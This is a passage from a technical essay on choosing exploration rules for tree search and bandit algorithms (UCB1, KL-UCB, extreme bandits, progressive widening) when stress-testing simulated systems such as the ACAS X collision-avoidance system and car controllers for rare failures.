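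Rescaling also doesn't separate likelihood from distance. A likelihood difference of 35 points becomes 0.007 on the new scale, and a distance of 300 feet becomes 0.06. The first failure can change the scale abruptly. In Koren and colleagues' pole-balancing example, every harmless run receives a penalty of 10,000, and the distance term adds up to 1,000. Until a failure occurs, all runs share the penalty, so it cancels out. After that, the range is up to eleven times as wide, and the differences between harmless runs shrink by the same factor. A tester could avoid this by rescaling miss distances and likelihoods separately, or by switching to a smaller c in branches where most runs fail.

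Another option is UCB-Tuned, Auer and colleagues' variant of UCB1, which uses the observed variance of the returns to set the scale of the bonus. Garivier and Cappé tested it on five arms with graded rewards between 0 and 10, where most rewards were small, and it did far better than the standard rule. They also call it a very risky algorithm because it sometimes neglects the best arm for too long.

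### When a run either fails or doesn't

Some safety requirements have no useful miss distance, so a run earns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. These rewards fit the 0-to-1 range for which Auer and colleagues designed UCB1, but the exploration bonus is still much too large when failures are rare.

Suppose random continuations of one seed fail once in 1,000 runs, and those of another once in 10,000. The gap Δ is 0.0009, so the UCB1 guarantee of 8 ln n / Δ² allows 9.9 million times ln n runs of the worse seed, which is more than the whole search if the search has a million runs. Under the UCB1 formula, such a search would give about 440,000 runs to the worse seed and find about 600 failures, compared with 550 for an even split and 1,000 for a search that always used the better seed.

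The bonus is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. That includes a fair coin, which has a variance of 1/4. An outcome that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a variance of about 1/1,000, so its average converges much faster than the bonus allows for.

KL-UCB replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a measure suited to yes-or-no outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two failure rates p and q is

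d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence d(p, q) describes how quickly runs at a true rate of p make a rate of q implausible. After n runs, the data are typically about e^(n·d(p, q)) times more likely under p than under q. For each arm, KL-UCB finds the highest rate q still compatible with the record, meaning that nᵢ · d(observed rate, q) is at most ln n. It then plays the arm with the highest such q. Garivier and Cappé proved that in the long run the worse arm receives at most about ln n / d(p, q) trials, where p is its own rate and q is the better arm's. For yes-or-no rewards, this matches the lower bound that Lai and Robbins established.

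For the two seeds, d is 0.00067, and 1/d is about 1,500. The same example gives the following limits for other rules.

| Rule | Runs of the worse seed, as a multiple of ln n | In a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1, original guarantee | 9,900,000 | no limit |
| UCB with the smaller constant, c = 0.71 | 617,000 | no limit |
| UCB-V | 23,000 | 324,000 |
| KL-UCB | 1,500 | 21,000 |

The last column leaves out lower-order terms, so the limit for KL-UCB is approximate. If it holds, KL-UCB finds about 980 failures in a million runs.

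*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) identifies the ordinary UCB rule as the version of KL-UCB for normally distributed rewards. A normal distribution is a poor description of a result that is 0 in 999 cases out of 1,000.

UCB-V is the variance-based rule that Audibert and colleagues analysed. Its bonus has two parts,

√(2Vᵢ E / nᵢ) + 3bE / nᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the observed variance of arm i and E is slightly more than ln n. The second part is a correction, needed because the observed variance can be too low by chance. For the two seeds, the variance accounts for only about 1,200 of the 23,000 in the table, and the correction for the rest. Garivier and Cappé found UCB-V disappointing in their experiments for the same reason. An inferior arm's trials grow no faster than ln n, so the correction never becomes negligible.

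UCB-V still performs much better than UCB1 as failures get rarer. *UCB-min* (2026) states that UCB-V's regret bound improves on UCB1's when the variances are small relative to b. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (2026) restates the guarantee in a form that implies at most a constant times (σ²/Δ² + 1/Δ) ln n trials of an inferior arm with variance σ². If both failure rates fall by a factor of ten, this limit and the one for KL-UCB grow about tenfold, while the limit for UCB1 grows a hundredfold.

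The strongest experimental evidence concerns rewards that are only moderately rare. Garivier and Cappé tested ten arms. The best arm gave a reward 10% of the time, and the others did so 5%, 2% or 1% of the time. KL-UCB beat UCB by a wider margin than in their test with reward rates of 80% and 90%, and KL-UCB's regret was close to the theoretical minimum. Safety testers often face rates hundreds or thousands of times lower, and they search a tree instead of choosing repeatedly among fixed arms.

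### What a single failure is worth

Suppose each of the two seeds has had 1,000 runs, and the first has produced the only failure so far. UCB1 runs the first seed about 16 more times before returning to the second, while KL-UCB runs it about 440 more times. If the first seed's true failure rate is one in 1,000, the chance of another failure is 1.6% in 16 runs and 36% in 440.

A tester can get nearly the same effect from the ordinary UCT formula by reducing c to √(2p), where p is the failure rate of the better seeds. For p = 1/1,000, c is 0.045 instead of 1.41, and the search then gives the first seed about 460 more runs because of its single failure. But the tester has to guess p, and if the guess is much too low, the search keeps running the first seed that happens to fail and neglects others that fail more often.

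Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best arm identification in rare events*, study how to identify the best arm with a chosen level of confidence. Their main application is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks, but they also mention simulations of rare events such as a factory shutdown. The best existing methods repeatedly solve an optimisation problem based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes a lot of computation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat the number of successes as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events. For rewards of a single size, this simplifies the divergence to p ln(p/q) + q − p. In the two-seed example, the simplified value is off by less than 0.1%.

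Their algorithm ran 6 to 12 times faster than the existing one and needed 1% to 13% more trials. The extra trials are acceptable in advertising because viewers are plentiful. In stress testing, each trial is a simulator run, and if runs are slow, the extra trials can take more time than the faster calculation saves. The analysis also implies that, for every method that guarantees a given confidence, the number of trials grows at least in inverse proportion to the smallest reward probability among the arms.

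### Before the first failure

No choice of bonus avoids the long wait for a first failure. If a seed has had nᵢ runs without a failure, its KL-UCB value is 1 − n^(−1/nᵢ), or roughly ln n / nᵢ. Its observed variance is zero, so its UCB-V value is just the correction term. Both values depend only on the number of runs, so until the first failure both rules choose the seed with the fewest runs, as UCB1 does.

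With the two seeds above, the search keeps spreading its runs evenly for about 1,800 runs on average. This phase lasts much longer if most seeds are harmless. If the root has 320 seeds and only one can lead to a failure, at a rate of one in 1,000, finding the first failure takes 320,000 runs on average.

The first failures can also mislead the search. Audibert and colleagues examined problems in which the best arm sometimes gives a reward below the average of a worse arm. Rare failures always meet this condition, because even the most dangerous seed usually gives a reward of 0. In such problems, the regret of a UCB strategy tends to grow with ln n in most searches, but in proportion to n in the few where the best arm does badly early on. Audibert and colleagues suggest more exploration when the risk of a very bad result matters. A tester who can run only one search per encounter therefore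 has reason to choose a larger bonus than the one that is best on average.

### What the bonus measures in a deterministic simulator

A slot machine pays different amounts on successive plays, and the UCB bonus allows for that noise. The simulator in the ACAS X tests has none, since replaying a complete list of seeds reproduces the run exactly. The results for the first seed in a list still vary because the search continues with different seeds each time, so the uncertainty is about the continuations the search hasn't tried.

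This uncertainty depends on how much of the encounter is left. At the last second, a single run shows everything about a seed. The UCT rule still gives that seed a bonus, which grows as the search visits its alternatives, and eventually the search repeats the run without gaining any information. The search can also repeat a failure already in the tree. A program could avoid this by closing branches that have no untried continuation.

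At the first second, almost any outcome is still possible. After six harmless random continuations, the share of continuations that fail could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A constant c is the same at early and late nodes, whereas the observed variance is usually lower at late ones because there is little time left to change the outcome. But the variance can also be close to zero when all the runs so far were harmless and an untried one ends in a collision, as with the sudden dives among the ACAS X failures.

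The confidence level is only approximate inside a tree. The 39% figure assumes six independent random draws. Rollouts meet this assumption, but in the stored part of the tree the search more often chooses continuations that did well before, so the runs below a node are not a random sample.

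## Does averaging returns suit a search for one extreme outcome?

UCT ranks branches by their average return. Ranking each branch by its run that came closest to failure would suit a tester better, and it can produce the opposite order.

In an example that leaves out the log-likelihoods, an encounter has two possible opening moves, A and B. After A, the aircraft always pass 600 feet apart. After B, they pass 3,000 feet apart in 999 of 1,000 runs and collide in the remaining one.

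| Branch | Mean return | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|
| A, always a near miss | −600 | −600 |
| B, usually harmless | −2,997 | 0 |

One run is enough to learn everything about branch A, but UCT still gives A nearly all the runs, and the extra ones are wasted. For returns that range over 3,000 feet, the UCB1 guarantee requires c ≈ 4,200. With that value, B gets about 26 of the first 10,000 runs, and the chance of finding the collision is 2.6%. Splitting the runs evenly would raise that chance to 99.3%. UCT would need about 10¹³⁹ runs in total before B had received 1,000. With c = 100, as in the ACAS X tests, B would in practice never get a second run.

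Some of the ACAS X collisions, such as those after a sudden climb or dive, resemble branch B. MCTS-SA keeps its best run, but it still uses average returns to choose where to search. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT converges on the best action in the long run, because it visits the best continuation of a branch more and more often, but it has to find that continuation first.

### Aiming for low simple regret

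One possible remedy is to stop rewarding the search for good results during the trials. Bubeck and colleagues put their trade-off between cumulative and simple regret into a formula. Suppose a strategy keeps its cumulative regret below a constant times some function ε(n) on every set of yes-or-no arms. Then for any three or more such arms with different success rates below 1, there is an order of the arms for which

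expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms and D is a constant that depends on the arms. For UCB1, ε(n) is ln n, so the simple regret can't fall faster than a power of n. With an even split it falls exponentially.

The proof concerns the case in which the best arm and the worst arm have both produced only zeros, so the player can't tell them apart and will sometimes recommend the wrong one. For ordinary arms this case is unlikely, and more trials of each arm make it exponentially less likely. UCB1 runs fewer of those trials because it treats an arm that has produced only zeros as inferior. When failures are rare, the case is common. A seed that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 97% chance of showing only zeros after 26 runs.

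Strategies for low simple regret therefore spread their runs more evenly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe one called Successive Rejects, which drops the arm with the lowest average after each of K − 1 phases. After n runs, its simple regret is of the order of exp(−c′n / (H ln K)), where c′ is a constant, H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the inferior arms, and Δᵢ is the gap between the mean returns of the best arm and arm i. If one seed fails once in 1,000 runs and another once in 10,000, H is about 1.2 million, so the bound is weak until the search has made millions of runs.

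Simple regret is also defined by the mean. This is fine with yes-or-no rewards, because the mean of a seed is its failure rate. With miss distances, A has the lowest simple regret in the example, so a search that split its trials evenly would find the collision in B and still recommend A.

### Bandits that seek the largest reward

Another line of research changes the target itself. In the max K-armed bandit, or extreme bandit, only the largest single reward counts. Carpentier and Valko's *Extreme bandits* (2026), the online posting of a conference paper from 2014, defines the extreme regret after n trials as

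max over arms k of E[largest of n rewards from arm k] − E[largest reward the strategy collected].

One of Carpentier and Valko's experiments is similar to the example with A and B. The first of three arms gives an average reward of 3. The second gives nothing 80% of the time and otherwise draws from a distribution with a much heavier tail, for an average of 2.2. Over 10,000 trials, the largest reward averages about 1,200 from the first arm and about 10,500 from the second. UCB eventually concentrated on the first arm. Their algorithm, ExtremeHunter, had a lower extreme regret. In another experiment, the arm with the heaviest tail also had the highest mean, and UCB did well, identifying the best arm sooner than ExtremeHunter.

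ExtremeHunter estimates the shape of each arm's tail and plays the arm whose largest reward over n trials could plausibly be highest. It relies on the strong assumption that rewards follow a second-order Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a reward above x is close to C·x^(−α), here with α above 1, and the gap between the two shrinks as x grows. The player must also know a lower bound on how fast the gap shrinks. Under these conditions, the extreme regret is guaranteed to become negligible, as n grows, compared with the largest reward that the best arm would give.

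Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022) assume much less in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*. They require only that one arm dominates, meaning that its rewards exceed any value above some threshold at least C times as often as any other arm's, with C greater than 1. They also found that comparing two arms by their single largest rewards is unreliable, because the chance of ranking them wrongly may fall only as a small power of the number of trials. They instead divide each arm's rewards into batches, take the largest reward in each batch, and compare the medians of these maxima. Once the batches are long enough, the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of batches. For a seed that fails once in 1,000 runs, each batch needs at least 693 runs to be more likely than not to contain a failure.

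Both papers assume that rewards have no upper limit. Rewards in stress testing usually have one, because a miss distance can't fall below zero and every failure earns the same bonus. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) points out that when rewards are capped, extreme regret vanishes for any strategy that keeps trying every arm, including plain random choice. A tester therefore needs to know how long the regret takes to vanish under each strategy.

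In *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2015) measure how long a strategy takes to match the best single arm. They count the trials the strategy needs for its expected best result to equal that arm's after T trials, then divide by T. They prove that for every strategy there is a set of K arms on which this ratio never settles below K, however large T becomes. Splitting trials evenly among the arms never gives a ratio above K, because each arm has had T trials after K·T in total. Without assumptions about the arms, therefore, no strategy can guarantee a better ratio than an even split.

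The arms in their proof resemble a safe system in that nearly every trial gives the lowest possible reward. Higher rewards exist, each rarer than the last, and are assigned to arms at random. An arm that produced the last success is no more likely than the others to produce the next, rarer one. A system whose rarest failures have nothing in common with its less rare ones would behave in the same way.

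The best arm can also depend on the number of runs. In the example with A and B, a tester who must choose one branch gets the smallest expected closest distance from A for up to 1,608 runs and from B for more. A tester who may switch does best by running A once and then only B. Nishihara and colleagues give a similar example with two trials, in which trying each arm once beats trying either arm twice.

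### A lower bound on the number of runs

David and Shimkin (2015), in *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, give a lower bound that does apply to limited rewards. Their strategy must return a run whose reward is within ε of the highest possible reward over all arms, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This is known as a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". They assume that the player knows a function G such that a run of any arm comes within ε of that arm's own highest reward with a probability of at least G(ε). Every strategy that meets the requirement then needs, on average, at least

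Σ ln(3/(20δ)) / (32·G(Θₖ)) runs,

where the sum covers all arms except one with the highest possible reward. Θₖ is the larger of ε and the amount by which arm k's highest reward falls short of the overall highest, up to the limit where G stops being valid. The proof requires G to be concave and δ to be below about 0.7%.

Suppose there are 320 seeds at the root, as in the ACAS X searches, and all have equally bad worst outcomes. If G(ε) is one in 1,000 and δ is 0.1%, the bound is 50,000 runs. Most of these runs check that no neglected seed has an even worse outcome. A tester can stop at the first failure if any failure will do, but not if the goal is to find the most likely one.

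David and Shimkin also propose an algorithm like UCB1 that adds its bonus to the largest reward an arm has given, instead of to the arm's mean reward. If G grows in proportion to ε, the bonus shrinks with 1/nᵢ rather than 1/√nᵢ. For the 320 seeds, the algorithm's guarantee requires 30 million runs, whereas choosing seeds at random needs 2.2 million. Random choice does better here because all the seeds are equally dangerous. In David and Shimkin's own example, only one of 10,000 arms can give the highest reward, and their algorithm needs about 350 million runs, while random choice needs 69 billion.

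Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) propose a simpler method in *Max K-armed bandit*. They count every reward below a threshold as zero and then apply an ordinary bandit strategy to the averages. In the example, a tester could give no reward for a run in which the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart. Branch A would then average zero, and B would overtake it with its first collision. But to set the threshold, Achab and colleagues need to know how much the tails of the two best arms differ. If a tester sets it too strictly, hardly any run earns a reward, and the search loses the guidance that miss distances provide.

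### Backing up the maximum

In a tree, the tester can also leave the rewards alone and change the backup, so that a node receives the best result below it rather than the average. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, offer a choice between the two. They note that the average underestimates the value of a node and the maximum overestimates it, and they use the power mean instead:

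V = (Σ wₐ · Qₐ^p)^(1/p),

where Qₐ is the value of action a and wₐ is its share of the visits. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. Values must be positive, so a tester would first rescale the returns. If 3,000 feet becomes 0 and a collision becomes 1, branch A has a value of 0.8 for every p. Suppose B has had 1,000 runs, each with a different continuation, and one of them ended in a collision.

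| p | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 0.80 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 31 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 0.80 | 1 |

A moderate p therefore isn't enough to favour a branch with one failure in 1,000 runs. Before the first collision, B has a value of 0 in every row. A maximum backup keeps the search from abandoning a branch that has already produced a failure or an unusually close approach. It doesn't help the search find a failure that comes without warning. Finding one still depends on the exploration bonus or on a rule that spreads runs evenly.

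### Tree search with minimum robustness

In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) built a search around the best result in each branch. They looked for runs in which simulated cars and a small robot violated formal requirements, and they scored each run by its robustness, which measures how far the run is from a violation. If a car must keep its speed below 120, robustness is 120 minus its highest speed, and a negative value means the car broke the limit. The tester wants low values, so the backup takes the minimum in each branch.

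For the car, Zhang and colleagues divided 30 seconds of driving into five stages and the possible combinations of throttle and brake into 15 regions. The tree chooses a region for each stage, and an optimiser chooses the exact throttle and brake values.

1. The search walks down the tree and adds a new node, which fixes the region for one more stage.
2. In place of a random rollout, a hill-climbing program spends 5 to 15 seconds trying inputs. It stays within the chosen regions, is free in later stages, and tries to push robustness down.
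3. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the value of the new node.
4. Each node above takes the lowest value among its children.
5. If no violation turns up after 20 to 40 such passes, the program climbs for another 300 seconds in the most promising sequence of regions.

Where all children of a node are already in the tree, the search picks the child with the highest value of

1 − R/R_max + c √(2 ln N / Nₐ),

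where R is the child's robustness, R_max is the highest robustness in the tree, and N and Nₐ are the visits to the node and to the child. Dividing by R_max rescales the first part to between 0 and 1, but one very safe region can then squeeze the differences between all the others. If R_max is 100 and the interesting regions lie between 5 and 10, their scores differ by at most 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with uniform random inputs and with Breach, an existing tool that runs the hill climbing alone. The table shows how many searches out of 10 succeeded when the hill climbing used an optimiser called CMA-ES.

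| Requirement | Random | Breach | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| S2: speed stays at 20 or more in third gear | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| S3: car can't hold a speed between 53 and 57 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| S4: no high speed followed by hard braking | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| S5: no sudden drop in engine speed | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Sbasic: fuel mixture stays within 5% of target | 6 | 10 | 10 |
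| Sstable: fuel mixture doesn't stay off target | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Strap: robot can't reach its goal | 4 | 10 | 10 |

S4 was designed to defeat hill climbing. The car violates it by reaching 100 within 29 seconds and then slowing to 65 or less in the last second. The robustness of an "either–or" requirement is the larger of two numbers, so lowering the smaller one doesn't change it, and hill climbing can get no reward for accelerating first. Tree search can keep a sequence that begins with full throttle and try different endings. On Sstable, random inputs beat both guided methods, which suggests that robustness points the search in the wrong direction there.

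The time limits were fair because both methods had 900 seconds, which tree search split into 40 climbs of 15 seconds and one of 300. Successful tree searches on S4 took longer, averaging 787 seconds against Breach's 209. With ten trials each, tree search's 7 successes against Breach's 4 could easily be chance, but tree search also succeeded more often with two other optimisers. Across all three, it succeeded on S4 in 22 of 30 trials and Breach in 4. Zhang and colleagues chose settings for each optimiser that worked well on these same requirements, which somewhat favours their method.

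It is much less clear that the UCT formula explains the gain. In the printed pseudocode, a new region starts with a visit count of zero, so its bonus is infinite and the search has to visit it once. With 15 regions, the first 15 passes add them to the root and the next 15 visit each of them. The formula then weighs robustness against the bonus in only the last 10 of 40 passes. The basic version of the search used 20 passes with the other two optimisers, so if the program follows the pseudocode, the formula never weighed the two. Yet these searches succeeded on S4 in 7 and 8 of 10 trials, where Breach had no success. The gain must come from many short climbs in different regions. A program that picked the regions at random might do as well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one, and they didn't compare the minimum with an average either.

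Their tests of c are more informative about the formula because they used 60 passes and only four regions per stage. All these tests concern S4, and the results are again successes out of 10.

| c | CMA-ES | Nelder–Mead variant | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 3 | 8 |

At c = 0.02 the search is almost greedy and does badly. From 0.2 upwards, the choice of c hardly matters. The formula already contains √2, so c = 1.0 is the UCB1 value. The number of regions made a larger difference to the Nelder–Mead variant, an optimiser with little exploration of its own. It succeeded in 4 of 10 trials with 4 regions per stage and in all 10 with 25, even though the formula was then used for far fewer decisions.

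### Random choice in place of the UCT formula

In the same year, some of the same researchers questioned the formula in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018). They observe that ordinary tree search reaches its goal many times and collects statistics about it, while a falsification program is expected to reach its goal once. They describe replacing such a statistic with the lowest robustness in the UCT formula as "plausible, but nevertheless questionable".

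The objection is theoretically sound. The UCB bonus is a confidence interval for an average, so nothing guarantees that a branch's true minimum lies within one bonus of the lowest robustness found so far. When UCT uses minimum robustness, its proof therefore no longer applies, and the formula is only a rule of thumb. David and Shimkin's bonus does apply to extreme values, but using it requires knowing G.

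Ernst and colleagues replace it with random choices and call the result adaptive Las Vegas tree search. The program builds an input segment by segment. It first picks a level of detail at random, with a strong preference for coarse levels. The coarsest contains only extreme values, such as full throttle with no brake, and finer levels add halves, then quarters, and so on. As the program uses up the coarse options, finer ones become more likely. Within the level, it picks one of these four rules with equal probability:

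- take a segment it hasn't tried at this point;
- take any segment it has tried;
- take the tried segment with the lowest robustness so far;
- take the tried segment whose best known continuation has the lowest robustness.

The last rule has the same purpose as a maximum backup. The program has no exploration constant. As long as both kinds of segment remain, it tries something new a quarter of the time, whatever the earlier results.

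Ernst and colleagues tested seven requirements, with 50 trials each and at most 300 simulations per trial. Their program found a violation in all 350 trials, CMA-ES in 296 and uniform random sampling in 214. Of CMA-ES's 54 failures, 44 were on a single requirement about speed in fourth gear. Robustness for this requirement is infinite until the car reaches that gear, so until then CMA-ES has no differences in robustness to guide its search. Random sampling found a violation of the same requirement in 49 of 50 trials.

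On a requirement for a fuel controller, the new program needed 3.9 simulations on average, while CMA-ES needed 121. A search can't learn much from three or four runs, so the violation must lie among the coarse inputs that the program tries first. Trying these first helps with car models, where extreme inputs often cause failures, but this advantage is unrelated to how the program balances old and new branches. Ernst and colleagues didn't run UCT with the same set of inputs, so their results don't test their objection to UCT.

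Most of these violations were also not rare. Ernst and colleagues believe that typical falsification problems have many violating inputs. The exception is a requirement that limits speed at low engine revolutions, which random sampling violated only twice in about 14,600 simulations, a lower rate than that of the near-collisions of ACAS X. The new program still found a violation in every trial, after an average of 48 simulations, and CMA-ES found one in 49 of 50 trials, after an average of 47. Both programs could follow a slope in the robustness values, which branch B in the aircraft example does not have.

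### Noisy simulators

The systems in Zhang and colleagues' tests are deterministic, so anyone can reproduce the best result in a branch. Some simulators draw random numbers that the tester doesn't control. The same disturbances may then cause a failure in one run and not in the next, which makes a maximum backup risky.

After a rare failure raises a branch's average return, later harmless runs pull the average back down, but they never lower the maximum. If a sequence of disturbances leads to a failure once in 100 runs and the search happens to sample that failure, a branch scored by its maximum keeps its perfect score through the 99 harmless repeats.

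Visiting a branch more often also inflates its maximum. Suppose two branches are equally dangerous, and the miss distance in each varies with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 300 feet. The closest miss in 1,000 runs of one branch will on average be 510 feet closer than the closest in 10 runs of the other. This leads the search to visit the first branch even more, which tends to raise its maximum further, although the exploration bonus counteracts this by favoring the less-visited branch.

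Dam and colleagues avoid part of this problem by applying their power mean only across the actions that the search can choose, while still averaging over the random outcomes of each action. A tester can do the same by repeating each sequence of disturbances, averaging the repeats and passing the best average up the tree. With ten repeats, the search can try only a tenth as many sequences for the same number of runs. Controlling the noise, as MCTS-SA does by choosing the random seed, takes fewer runs because each sequence then needs only one.

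## How fast should progressive widening add new disturbances?

Controlling the random seed makes every run repeatable, but a 32-bit seed gives the search about 4.3 billion possible moves at every second of an encounter, each of which can produce a different disturbance. Progressive widening makes the search reuse old seeds by limiting a node to about k·N^α children after N visits, where k is positive and α lies between 0 and 1.

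With the ACAS X settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the program draws new seeds at the root on visits 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the gaps slowly lengthen. Around the 2,000th visit, it draws a new seed on about one visit in seven. Around the millionth, it would be about one in 19.

Widening also adds exploration, because the program runs each new seed immediately, whatever the exploration constant c. In an ACAS X search of 2,000 runs, 320 go to new seeds at the root even if c is zero.

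### Progressive widening in Go

*Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* describes the original version of progressive widening, which Coulom built into Crazy Stone. It adds moves far more slowly than the ACAS X rule. After an initial phase of random play from a position, the program considers only the n best moves, and it adds the nth move after 100 × (1.4^(n−1) − 1) simulations. It adds the second move after 40 simulations, the third after 96 and the tenth after 1,966, by which point the ACAS X rule would have added 316 seeds.

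Ten moves were enough for Crazy Stone because it added the most promising ones first. Coulom trained the ranking on 652 games between strong players, treating each move they chose as a win over all the other legal moves. The top-ranked move matched the human's choice 34.9% of the time. Against the program GNU Go, widening raised Crazy Stone's win rate from 68% to 91% on the small board and from 0% to 37.5% on the full-size board.

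Coulom notes that Chaslot and colleagues independently invented the same method under the name "progressive unpruning". Cazenave contrasts both with SHOT, which starts with every possible move and gradually drops some. There are billions of seeds, so a tester couldn't start SHOT with all of them, but could draw a fixed batch and narrow it down.

MCTS-SA has no ranking of seeds and adds them in random order. The results from Go come from widening combined with a good ranking, so they are weak evidence of how well widening works in stress testing.

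The cap k·N^α appears in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* (Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues, 2011), which notes that the rule doesn't require the user to know in advance when the search will stop. According to the paper, for the rule to find good actions eventually, the sequence of new actions must come arbitrarily close to every possible action, and similar actions must earn similar rewards.

### Double progressive widening

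Limiting the number of actions isn't enough if the same action can lead to infinitely many states. Couëtoux and colleagues demonstrated this with a small problem. A player starts at position 0 and takes two steps, each of a chosen length between 0 and 1. Random noise lengthens each step by up to 0.01. After each step, the player earns 70 points at a position below 1, nothing between 1 and 1.7, and 100 points beyond 1.7. The best plan is to stop just short of 1 and then jump past 1.7, for a total of 170 points.

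Because of the noise, the first step never leads to exactly the same position twice. The search therefore has no record of the position from which it makes each second step, and it never learns to jump. From position 0.9, a random second step earns only 27 points on average, for a total of 97. A first step of almost zero looks better, because nearly any second step from there stays on safe ground and the total is 140. In the experiments, the search with ordinary widening settled on 140 points, and giving it more computing time made its results worse.

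Double progressive widening also caps the number of different next states that the tree stores for each action. While the number is below this second cap, the program simulates the action and stores any new state. At the cap, the program reuses a stored state, picked with probability proportional to how often it has come up. With this change, the search reached 170 points. On a more realistic problem of managing water and nuclear energy stocks, Couëtoux and colleagues found that the second cap had "disappointingly little effect".

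A simulator controlled by seeds doesn't need the second cap because, as Lee and colleagues explain, each seed leads to only one next state. If some of the noise were outside the tester's control, MCTS-SA would still avoid this trap, because its nodes are lists of seeds rather than states. It would return to the same list and average over the resulting states. That would work well in the two-step problem because the noise is small. With larger noise, a single node could mix states that need different next moves.

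### How deep the ACAS X tree reaches

The 320 seeds at the root get about six visits each. If the search spreads its visits evenly, each seed has two or three children, most of which get two or three visits. The tree then covers the first four of the 50 seconds, and rollouts choose the disturbances for the other 46.

An uneven search goes deeper, but only up to a point. The greediest search would run every new seed once and give all remaining visits to one seed at each node. That seed would get about 1,680 of the 2,000 runs at the first second, about 1,400 at the next, and so on, and the tree would end after 24 seconds. In the two-aircraft test, Lee and colleagues give the times of two near-collisions, 36 and 48 seconds. When the search first found each of them, at least the last 12 seconds of disturbances must therefore have come from rollouts.

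This may matter less than it seems, because ACAS X typically issues its first instruction 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. Once the pilot follows an instruction, the aircraft's vertical movement is no longer random, although its turns and speed changes still are. In many encounters, the outcome therefore depends heavily on the early seconds, though much less so in collisions where an aircraft suddenly climbs or dives just before passing another.

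A tester can make the tree cover more of a run by having each decision last longer. If each seed determined five seconds of commands, a tree of four levels would cover 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues divided 30 seconds of driving into only five stages, so even a shallow tree covers most of a run. But with longer decisions, the search can no longer keep the first two seconds of a promising five-second stretch and change the other three.

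### What widening costs and gains

Suppose a failure requires a certain manoeuvre in the first second, and the disturbance model produces that manoeuvre once in 10,000 draws. There is about a 3% chance that at least one of the 320 seeds at the root produces it. In 2,000 independent random runs, each with a new first seed, the chance is 18%.

The restriction weakens with depth. If visits spread evenly, the 2,000 runs use about 1,000 different seeds for second 2 of the encounter, and every run draws a new seed from second 5 onwards. The search is therefore most likely to miss rare manoeuvres at the start of the encounter. A tester can partly avoid this by starting the simulation a few seconds earlier.

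In return, the search runs each seed more than once. This helps only if the search uses miss distances to identify promising seeds and gives them many more runs than the others. If every seed gets the same number of runs, the average number of failures is the same as with random simulation, but the failures come in clusters, so the chance of finding at least one is lower.

The next table continues the example with the rare manoeuvre. Even after the manoeuvre, a failure may depend on what happens later. The third column assumes that the search identifies the right seed and gives it 1,000 runs. This is generous, because a seed drawn late can't get that many.

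| Share of continuations that fail after the manoeuvre | 2,000 random runs | Tree search, right seed gets 1,000 runs | Tree search, right seed gets 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Each entry is the chance of finding a failure. Under the generous assumption, tree search does better than random simulation if fewer than about 16% of continuations fail. Its advantage is largest for failures that need several unusual events in a row, provided the miss distance shrinks after the first. Random simulation is better if one rare event is enough.

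If the simulator reports only whether a run failed, the search can't recognise a dangerous seed until one of its runs fails. Suppose one seed in 100 is dangerous, and one in ten of its continuations fails. A program that draws a new seed for every run needs 1,000 runs on average to find a failure. One that runs each seed up to six times before moving on needs about 1,280. Each harmless run makes it slightly less likely that the seed is dangerous, so a run from a new seed is always more likely to fail than another run from the same one.

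This reverses after a seed produces the first failure, because further runs of that seed fail one time in ten, whereas runs with new seeds fail one time in 1,000. Without a miss distance, a tester should therefore widen as fast as possible until a failure occurs and then almost stop widening. Fixed values of k and α don't allow this, but a program could easily switch between two settings.

### Bandit problems with more arms than trials

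Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, study the same choice without a tree. A player has more arms than trials, so most arms are never tried. Their algorithms draw a limited number of arms at random and apply upper confidence bounds to them. The number drawn depends on how likely a new arm is to be nearly as good as the best possible arm.

To make this precise, suppose the mean of a new arm lies within ε of the best possible mean with a probability of about ε^β. A large β means that nearly optimal arms are very rare. The best number of arms, K, for n trials then follows from balancing two losses:

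- Among K random arms, the best typically falls short by the ε for which K·ε^β = 1, which is K^(−1/β). Over n trials, this loses about n·K^(−1/β).
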